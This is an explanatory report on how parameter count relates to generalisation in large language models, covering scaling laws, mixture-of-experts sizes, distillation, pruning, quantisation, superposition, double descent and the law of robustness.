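# Parameter count and generalisation in large language models, and how small models fail under expert use

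## What parameters are, what generalisation means, and how models are made smaller

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or half-written code, it computes how likely each possible next word is and produces an answer by picking one word after another. The computation depends on numbers called the model's parameters. GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, had 175 billion of them. The largest model that anyone can download in late 2026 has 2.8 trillion.

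Running a model of that size is expensive, so developers also build much smaller ones, and some of these score close to the large models on standard tests. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such scores. Some argue that large models generalise broadly because they have so many parameters, and that a small model can match their scores without generalising as broadly. If they are right, small models should do worse under sustained expert use, in which a person qualified to judge the answers does real work with a model over many turns. Others think that most of a large model's parameters store memorised facts, which a model could reason well without. Much of the dispute depends on terms that people use loosely.

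### Parameters, total and active

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model. Training sets it. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at the start of training every parameter has a more or less random value, so the predictions are noise. The training program then works through an enormous body of text. At each position it takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next and turns it into a penalty, the loss:

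L(θ) = −log p(next token | preceding tokens, θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program nudges all of them that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens the developer stops and freezes the numbers. No single parameter holds a fact or a rule, since each nudge spreads over a great many of them.

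In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most of the largest open models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains that a large share of a model's parameters sits in its feed-forward blocks, the layers that do much of the computing between steps of reading the context. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, which the computer must store, and its active parameters, which it uses for any one token.

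Total and active parameter counts can differ widely, as they do in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, a ratio of about 27 to 1. If each expert consists of three matrices with the published dimensions of 3,584 by 3,072, the usual arrangement for this type of layer, it holds about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts would hold 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The router picks 16 of the 896 experts in each layer for each token, so the chosen experts account for only about 49 billion of the active parameters. The rest are in parts of the model that every token passes through.

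In this report, a small model is one with roughly a tenth or less of the parameters of the largest models of its time. For open models in late 2026, that threshold was near 280 billion total parameters, so GPT-3 would now count as small. Industry usage is often much narrower. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026), the market-research firm Omdia finds that "small" increasingly means 7 to 14 billion parameters, up from around 100 million.

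### Recall and generalisation

Generalisation is doing well on inputs unlike those seen in training, as opposed to recalling or closely matching training examples. A model can answer "What is 7 × 8?" by recall, because the question and answer appear together on many web pages. But there are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, such as 48,317 and 90,226, so a model that consistently multiplies them correctly without a calculator must have some procedure for multiplying. Most real questions fall between these two cases. A textbook problem with the numbers changed looks new, but a model can often solve it by matching it to the original, so a test made of such problems overstates how well the model generalises.

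A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising a passage or by learning a rule that predicts it, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this kind of training to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models get so good at this that they can recite the SHA hashes of common numbers, which are long strings of apparently random characters. Karpathy complained that the examples of thinking in the training text are "entangled" with knowledge, so it is hard to teach one without the other.

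A 2022 experiment at OpenAI provides a clearer example. Researchers trained a network on a simple operation, such as division, and kept training long after progress seemed to have stopped. According to *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the network first memorised its examples, and then a standard pressure towards smaller parameter values favoured simpler and simpler ways of encoding them, until the network learned the operation itself. Its performance on problems outside the training set then jumped, and the researchers named this delayed jump "grokking". The network got every training example right both before and after the jump, so only unfamiliar problems could reveal the change.

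### Four routes to a cheaper model

The simplest way to make a model smaller is to train a small one on more text. Ege Erdil (2024) explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. A developer can therefore halve the model and double the text while using about the same compute. The result may be worse than the best model that could have been trained with that compute, but it needs about half as much compute for each answer. For a company with millions of users, that saving soon outweighs the loss in quality. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in versions of 70 billion parameters, but the Llama 3 version took far more compute to train.

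Distillation trains a small model on the outputs or output probabilities of a larger existing model, called the teacher. In the first method, the teacher generates a large set of answers, and the small model learns to continue text as the teacher did. Output probabilities provide more information, because ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the probabilities also show which other tokens were nearly as likely and which were very unlikely. The first method requires access only to the teacher's answers, so outsiders can use it on a model they do not own.

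Pruning removes single weights, whole layers or experts from a trained model. (Weights are the numbers that multiply a signal as it passes through the network, and they make up most of the parameters.) Engineers typically estimate how much each piece matters on a sample of text, delete those that matter least, and briefly train the remaining model to repair the damage. The choice of sample matters because a piece that contributes little on everyday English may contribute a lot on Finnish tax law. Pruning a mixture-of-experts model may also leave the computation per token unchanged. Deleting half of Kimi K3's experts would remove well over a trillion parameters, but the active parameter count would hardly change if the router still selected 16 experts per token.

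Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but keeps the same number of parameters. Training commonly uses 16 bits per number. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one and keeps a shared scale factor for each small group of parameters. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) puts the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at four, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Willison compared the files of two earlier models from the same company and noted that Kimi K2 took up 1.03 terabytes and the later K2 Thinking only 594 gigabytes, a difference he attributed to four-bit storage.

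Whoever runs a model can round its parameters after training to save resources, or the developer can include rounding in training so that the parameters adjust to it. Moonshot included rounding in Kimi K3's training, starting from the stage at which it taught the model to follow instructions. Results for one kind of quantised model may not apply to the other.

In this terminology, a reduced model is one derived from a larger model by distillation, pruning or quantisation. A reduced model can still be large, such as a four-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, and a small model trained only on ordinary text is not reduced. If the four-bit copy fails at something the original could do, the number of parameters cannot be the cause, because both models have the same number.

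### Three claims in one word

People who write that large models "generalise better" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

They may mean that more parameters store more facts, mostly long-tail knowledge that appears rarely in the training text, since even a modest model can name the capital of France. To test this, an examiner asks models of many sizes for increasingly obscure facts, without a search engine, and checks whether accuracy on the rare ones rises with parameter count. It helps to let the small models reason at length, because reasoning usually cannot recover a date or a dosage that the model never stored. Even if accuracy does rise with size, small models could still reason well. Karpathy expected something close to this. He thought that if large models first rewrote the training data into an ideal form, even GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter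 model from 2019, could become strong by 2024 standards, with perhaps a slightly lower score on a general-knowledge test because it would lack some chemistry facts.

A second meaning is that models with more parameters learn more from each token. This can be tested by training a large and a small model on the same text in the same order, stopping both at the same point, and comparing their predictions on new text. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size and its quantity of training text, summarise many such runs. Better predictions from the larger model would show that it had learned more from the same text, but not whether it had learned more facts or more rules, or whether its advantage was permanent. If the small model catches up after training on three times as much text, then the benefit of size is that the larger model needs less data, which matters most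 where data is scarce.

The strongest claim is that networks with more parameters learn better general rules, meaning that from the same examples they find a truer or simpler pattern that also holds for cases the examples don't cover. Its defenders often have in mind overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. This claim is also the hardest to test. The problems must be unlike anything in the training text, and the examiner must supply every fact they require, because otherwise the larger model can do better just by remembering more facts. The most informative comparison would start with a large and a small model that score equally on familiar problems, then give both increasingly unfamiliar ones. If a gap appears but closes when the small model gets a reference book, that suggests the larger model's advantage came from stored facts.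 If the gap remains, that is better evidence that the larger model learned better rules, though it may still have memorised more problems similar to those in the test.

Specialists can use this distinction to judge whether a search engine would fix a model's error. If a small model invents the date of an obscure court ruling, it hasn't stored that fact, and a search engine could supply it, but search won't fix the error if the model has been given the full text of the ruling and still misapplies it to an unusual set of facts.

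### How large models have become

Leading language models grew for several years and then became smaller. Erdil traces the growth from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion two years later, and to GPT-4 in March 2023, with a reported 1.8 trillion. By December 2024, Erdil estimated, leading models were about an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4, with roughly 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erdil inferred these figures from price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens a second and $30 per million for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil allowed that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Open models gave firmer support for the trend, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123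 billion, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gave four reasons. Demand after ChatGPT made the cost of running a model matter more than the cost of training it, which favoured training small models for longer and distilling them from larger ones. A revised scaling law from 2022 favoured fewer parameters and more text for the same compute. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, so each token has to be cheap. Developers had also begun to spend compute on generating better training text, which raises the cost of training without making the model larger.

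Despite this, Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Erdil expected the larger of two models to gain more from equal and growing reasoning budgets, because the smaller one might lose coherence over long contexts or lack the pattern recognition that harder problems need. Erdil offered no experiment to support this conjecture, which concerns the same weakness now in dispute. Erdil also forecast an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that parameter counts would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

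Growth in open models has since confirmed the upward turn. Open models stayed near one trillion parameters for a while (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*), and several are still about that size, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (akmaier, *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*) and Mistral Large 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral announced its model in October, with the weights to follow three weeks later. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). Kimi K3 was the first open model to exceed the size reported for GPT-4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Its October successor is the same model with more training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). In July, another Chinese company, MiniMax, was planning an open model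 with 2.7 trillion parameters (Constantin, 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*).

| Open model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Erdil |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Franzen |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | akmaier |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |

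Between Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3, the total parameter count rose sevenfold while the active count fell by three quarters. Whether the largest open models have grown since 2024 therefore depends on which count is used, and so does the meaning of any claim that size improves generalisation. The number of facts a model stores plausibly depends on the total, but it is much less clear which count determines the quality of the rules it learns.

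Part of the growth is due to hardware. A model runs best when its parameters fit in the fast memory of one tightly linked group of chips. According to *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Nvidia's older eight-chip servers hold 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes and its newer racks hold 14 to 20, which makes models with about ten times as many total parameters practical in 2026. Kimi K3, stored at four bits per parameter, would nearly fill the older server with the most memory.

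By contrast, Omdia's figures, published in April 2026 before Kimi K3, show the parameter counts of frontier models growing by only about 5% a year since 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the tenfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, unless Omdia starts its count from the experimental mixture-of-experts models of 2021, some of which already had more than a trillion parameters.

Closed laboratories mostly do not publish the sizes of their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose. It gave six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI, no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Outsiders' estimates are very loose, and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cited by Alan D. Thompson, runs from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters. Elon Musk has disclosed some sizes for xAI's models. According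 to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and in April 2026 that models of 6 and 10 trillion were in training. Grok 5 had not appeared by early December. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported in June that xAI had built Grok 4.5 on a model of 1.5 trillion parameters, which is half the size of the Grok 3 and Grok 4 base.

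## Why a larger model learns more from the same text

Of two language models trained on the same text, the larger usually predicts new text better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, and with plentiful text, each doubling of the parameters cut it by about 5%. Larger models also reached any given loss after fewer training steps and less text.

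Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Contrary to the earlier advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They had trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They attributed part of the disagreement to the step size, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so when they measured a model partway through, the step size had not finished falling and the result looked worse than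 that of a short run with its own schedule. This made extra text seem less valuable than it was. DeepMind tested its finding by training Chinchilla, using the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, over seven points higher than Gopher.

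### What a smaller model would need to catch up

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it would remain even if the text were unlimited. B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the scale of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each one shrinks.

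The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the text penalty is 0.163, for a loss of 1.94. A 7-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.183, so its text penalty must fall to 0.064 to reach the same loss. That takes about 40 trillion tokens, which is nearly thirty times as much text and almost three times as much compute. Below about 3 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties together, so a model that small can't reach the same loss with any amount of text.

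These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind had rounded the constants too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, which the original team confirmed. The corrections make the small model's position worse:

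| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Text a 7-billion model needs to match Chinchilla | Smallest model that could ever match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 40 trillion tokens | 2.9 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 106 trillion tokens | 3.9 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | no amount | 10.7 billion |

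With the re-fitted constants, the 7-billion-parameter model would approach a loss of 2.00 if it trained on unlimited text. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach that loss after about 640 billion tokens, less than half of its training text.

These figures are imprecise. DeepMind's longest run for the fit used about 500 billion tokens, so the estimate of 40 trillion extrapolates to about eighty times that amount. Restoring two digits that were rounded off one exponent also more than doubles the estimate. Still, under all three sets of constants, a small model's loss has a floor that more text cannot lower. The formula also assumes that both models train in the same way on the same kind of text. A newer 7-billion-parameter model may well beat Chinchilla on a test because its developer filtered the text better or distilled the model from a stronger one, much as Llama 3.3 overtook the far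 larger original GPT-4.

The re-fit also supports Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's own constants implied about 70. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and developers who want a model that takes less compute to run use far more tokens per parameter. The text penalty then shrinks towards zero, and the size penalty makes up a growing share of the remaining penalty.

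### Whether each token is worth more to a larger model

Taken literally, Hoffmann's formula does not make a token more valuable to a larger model. The effect of a little more text is the derivative of L with respect to D:

dL/dD = −bB/D^(b+1)

In the Chinchilla loss formula, the term for training text does not include the parameter count, N. After the same amount of training, another billion tokens would therefore lower the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model equally. The larger model needs less text to reach a given loss only because its size penalty is smaller from the start. Kaplan's earlier formula added the size and text terms before raising the sum to a power, so the reduction in loss from extra text depended on the size of the model.

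Researchers at Meta returned to this question in August 2026. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, took 404 runs from an existing collection called Farseer, added 134 of their own, and estimated how the benefit of extra text changes with model size. In Hoffmann's formula that change is exactly zero. In the measurements it was not zero anywhere on the Farseer grid, and it mostly favoured larger models. They proposed a formula with one more constant:

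L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Setting k to 1 recovers Hoffmann's version. The best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45, and any value below 1 means a larger model gains more from extra text. With the constants from Meta's runs, after 100 billion training tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model gains nearly twice as much from the next token as a 500-million-parameter model.

The strength of this effect seems to depend on the text and the training method. For Meta's runs, the new formula cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but for the largest Farseer models it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On DeepMind's original measurements and on a set of runs on computer code, k came out between 0.77 and 0.90, close to the simple sum. The evidence that larger models reach a given loss with less text is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they learn more from each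 token. If the second effect is real and large, extra parameters can make up for scarce text. The essayist Gwern has proposed making this trade with far larger models and far less text.

### Too many concepts for the space

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a paper from MIT (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), offers one explanation of why size helps, which a fitted curve does not provide. It starts from how models represent concepts. While a model processes a token, it holds its working state as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the m-dimensional space of such lists. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, and language contains far more concepts than that, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

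Overlap between the directions that represent concepts causes interference. If the directions for "tort" and "torque" are not quite perpendicular, a text about one weakly activates the other and slightly distorts the prediction. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two randomly chosen directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width m halves this kind of error, however many concepts share the space.

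The MIT researchers studied this in a toy network that compresses many features into m numbers, where m is the network's width, and then reconstructs them. When the network represented all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many patterns of common and rare features. A network can instead represent the common features cleanly and drop the rest, and then the loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a critical width separates these cases in the same kind of toy model. Below that width, some features get almost no representation and the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, every feature has a direction and the loss falls as 1/m.

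In real open models, the MIT team measured a loss inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. DeepMind's Chinchilla data gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are a little below the predicted value of 1. Developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider, so the parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of the width m. An error proportional to 1/m is therefore roughly proportional to N^(−1/3), which is close to the scaling laws' fitted values of a, 0.34 and 0.35. A model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.2 times as wide, but that cuts the interference by more than half.

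The theory predicts that this power law should end, perhaps with some delay, once the width reaches the size of the vocabulary, because the model then has room for a separate direction for every token. That point is far away. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) calculates the best proportions for Chinchilla, and a dense model with those proportions and a width of 50,257 would have about 24 trillion parameters. Many newer models have larger vocabularies, so they would need to be even wider.

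The matching exponents suggest a cause but do not establish it. A 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, points out that the measurements concern the output head, the final layer that turns the working state into token probabilities, and leave open what happens in the rest of the network. An older explanation, which Liu and Gore themselves call the mainstream view, is that the skills and facts in text range from very common to very rare, and models learn the common ones first, so a larger model learns more of the rare ones. This would also produce a power law if the frequencies follow one.

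The two explanations imply different weaknesses in a small model. If the older one is right, the model has never learned some rare skills and should fail at them consistently. If interference is the main cause, the model has learned nearly everything imprecisely and should make scattered errors, with more of them when a question involves many related concepts. A specialist could in principle tell these patterns apart, but a loss curve averages over both.

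Liu and Gore also disagree with Videau and colleagues about how size and text combine. They add separate penalties for text, width and depth, treat any interaction as a minor correction, and report a good fit to the Farseer runs. Videau and colleagues find that, in the same collection of runs, a simple sum is off by several percent where size and text are most out of proportion. Small models trained on enormous amounts of text are an extreme case of that imbalance, so their loss is among the hardest to predict with a simple sum.

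### A mathematical guarantee for new text

A model could reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new tokens than on its training tokens. The idea is that a model that can be stored in few bits relative to the amount of training text cannot hold the details peculiar to that text. If it still predicts the text well, it must be relying on patterns that also hold for new tokens.

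In simplified form, their bound is:

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C log V + S√C + √(2C) + Q

C is the model's complexity per training token, roughly (N/D) × (bits per parameter) × log 2. V is the size of the vocabulary, so log V is the loss from guessing at random. S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and Q is the increase in loss from rounding the parameters to a few bits. The remaining term, √(2C), comes from a technical step that limits the loss on any single token. Strictly, the guarantee applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed copy of the model.

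In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the extra terms add about 1.8 to a training loss of around 2. The guaranteed limit on test loss is therefore about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The guarantee is loose, since actual gaps between training and test loss are tiny, but it rules out pure memorisation.

The bound tightens as models grow along Hoffmann's optimal path, where N/D stays at about 1/20. Finzi and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. Larger models had less variable losses and were less affected by rounding, so S and Q both fell. Those terms are small, however, and the two largest, C log V and √(2C), do not shrink if C is measured by counting parameters. The researchers therefore also measured complexity as the information a model absorbs in training, which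 they estimated from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This information grew only about as fast as the square root of N, while the text grew in proportion to N, so the information per token fell. At Pythia's sizes, this measure gives a looser bound than counting parameters does. Extrapolation suggests it would give the tighter bound only from about 20 or 30 billion parameters upwards.

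The paper's title can suggest more than the theorem covers. The theorem compares a large model with a small one trained on proportionally less text. If both train on the same text, a model ten times larger has ten times the N/D, and the parameter-counting version of the bound gets looser. A small model trained far past 20 tokens per parameter gets a tighter guarantee than a compute-optimal one. So the theorem gives no reason to think small models memorise more. Their disadvantage comes from the size penalty, which means they predict even their own training text less well.

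### When equal loss hides different behaviour

New text of the same kind as the training text is also an easy test of generalisation. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that loss, even on unseen text, does not determine how a model behaves on inputs that the training text almost never contains. If they are right, a lower loss alone is not evidence that a larger model has found better general rules.

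Their main experiment used an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. Its two rules are that the numbers of a's and b's must match and that no a may follow a b. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, until its test loss was as low as possible. Then they gave it openings that already broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it would still balance the letters. It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They also trained one version with extra examples that encouraged balancing on such openings and another with examples that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. The test loss did not reflect this difference because openings like abaa never occur in correct sentences.

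Ordinary language has few impossible inputs, so Reizinger and colleagues add a proof for rare ones. The proof uses a simplified mathematical model of text and concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take a model with this ability and swap its top two answers on long prompts of the relevant form, leaving everything else unchanged. The model loses the ability, but its average loss barely changes because such prompts are so improbable. The same arithmetic applies to specialist subjects. If one token in a million comes from a narrow field and a model's loss there is worse by 5, its average loss rises by only 0.000005. By comparison, the re-fitted scaling law predicts that the best possible 7-billion-parameter model would have a loss 0.025 higher than Chinchilla's.

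These cases were constructed, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set, and found that the loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell as the loss on familiar text fell. This is good evidence that improvements carry over to other ordinary prose, but weaker evidence about a legal argument or an unfamiliar type of proof, where a few tokens are decisive and an average over the whole document can hide them.

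*Position* also describes a 2023 experiment in which other researchers compared a small transformer with a larger one that could copy its calculations exactly. When trained, the larger network reached the same loss as the small one but found a different solution, one less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. After further training on specific tasks, the accuracy of the two differed by 10%. Size therefore affected what the network learned even though the loss was the same, as defenders of the strongest claim about parameters would expect. But the researchers measured performance after this further training, so the result does not show that the larger network would have handled unfamiliar problems better without it.

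## The theorem that fitting data smoothly takes many parameters

Large neural networks fitted their training images exactly and still did well on new ones. Statisticians had long expected models that fit their training examples exactly to generalise badly. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, but one with too many also fits the accidents of its training examples, such as wrong labels, so they expected error on new examples to fall and then rise as models grew.

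In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that both patterns belong to one curve. They trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and varied its number of features. Each feature is a fixed function of the image, and training adjusts its weight. As the number of features grew, error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image exactly. At that size the network was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and went below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

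Belkin and colleagues explained the second fall in test error by smoothness. A network with barely enough features has essentially one way to fit every example, and that fit has to swing wildly between them. A larger network can fit them exactly in many ways, and their training method selected the fit with the smallest weights, which tends to be smoother. When they drew a curve through ten points, the overall size of the weights was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

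Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in modern image networks and in transformers trained to translate. The peak was highest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images, and without wrong labels it sometimes flattened into a plateau. Its position depended on training time as well as parameter count, because longer training lets the same network fit more examples. Extra data could also harm models near the peak. Some translation models got worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences, because fitting the larger set exactly took a larger model, which moved the peak to their size.

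The benefit of going past the peak can be modest. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% at the point of exact fit to 96.9% with about 93 parameters per training image. Double descent also occurs in models other than neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before Belkin's paper and reproduces it in a linear model. Mathematicians can derive the curve exactly in such simple cases, but according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete theory.

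### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the link between size and smoothness into a theorem. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope a function has anywhere:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs x and x′

If a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 32, moving an input by 0.01 can change the output by as much as 0.32. With a constant of 1, the same move changes it by at most 0.01.

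The theorem covers noisy data, in which the input does not fully determine the label. Even the true pattern then has some error on the training examples, called the noise level. A model with a lower training error than that must have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if a model with p parameters does this on n examples, each a list of d numbers, then with high probability

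Lip(f) ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

The "roughly" covers constants, logarithmic factors and a term for how far the error falls below the noise level.

Suppose a dataset has a million examples with a thousand numbers each. A million parameters are about enough to fit it, but the law then requires a Lipschitz constant of at least √1,000, or about 32. Ten million parameters lower this bound to 10, and a hundred million to about 3. The bound only reaches 1 at a billion parameters, which is n times d. The theorem scales inputs so that typical examples lie about 1 apart and labels run from −1 to 1, so a constant near 1 is about as smooth as a fit can be. A smooth fit therefore takes about d times as many parameters as a fit of any kind.

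The proof works by counting. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and we choose a single function before seeing the data. In a space of many dimensions, a function with gentle slopes gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, because of a property of the data called isoperimetry. The function therefore can't output +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/Lip²), and to match the coin flips the function would have to produce that rare output on about half the examples. Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/Lip²). In the example above, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, this bound is one in e to the power of a billion.

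Each setting of a model's parameters is a different function, and so another chance to fit the data. But p parameters give only about e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/Lip², and rearranging this inequality gives the law.

The proof depends on how many distinct functions a model can represent. It therefore needs parameters of limited size, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode an endless list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke point out that distillation offers no practical way around the law, because a large teacher can improve the bound for a small network only by a logarithmic factor. For a pruned network, the relevant parameter count is roughly the number of weights left. According to Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke later refined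 that count by adding the information that the choice of deleted weights carries about the data.

### What the law predicts for images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments from 2018 in which other researchers trained networks to withstand small, deliberate changes to MNIST digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, so the law predicts that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough, but it is much closer than the old rule of one parameter per example, which gives tens of thousands.

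Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on it had 100 million to 1 billion, so perhaps no robust model existed because nobody had built one large enough. Bubeck and Sellke called this discussion "highly speculative", and the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. Their estimate implies a dimension in the thousands, but they also cite a measurement of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to around 560 million parameters. Networks of that size already existed. They preferred a higher dimension because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

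### Smoothness is not a general rule

The law sets a minimum number of parameters for fitting noisy data smoothly, but a model that meets it may still be jagged. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of network stayed fragile however many parameters it had, while another became robust once p reached about nd.

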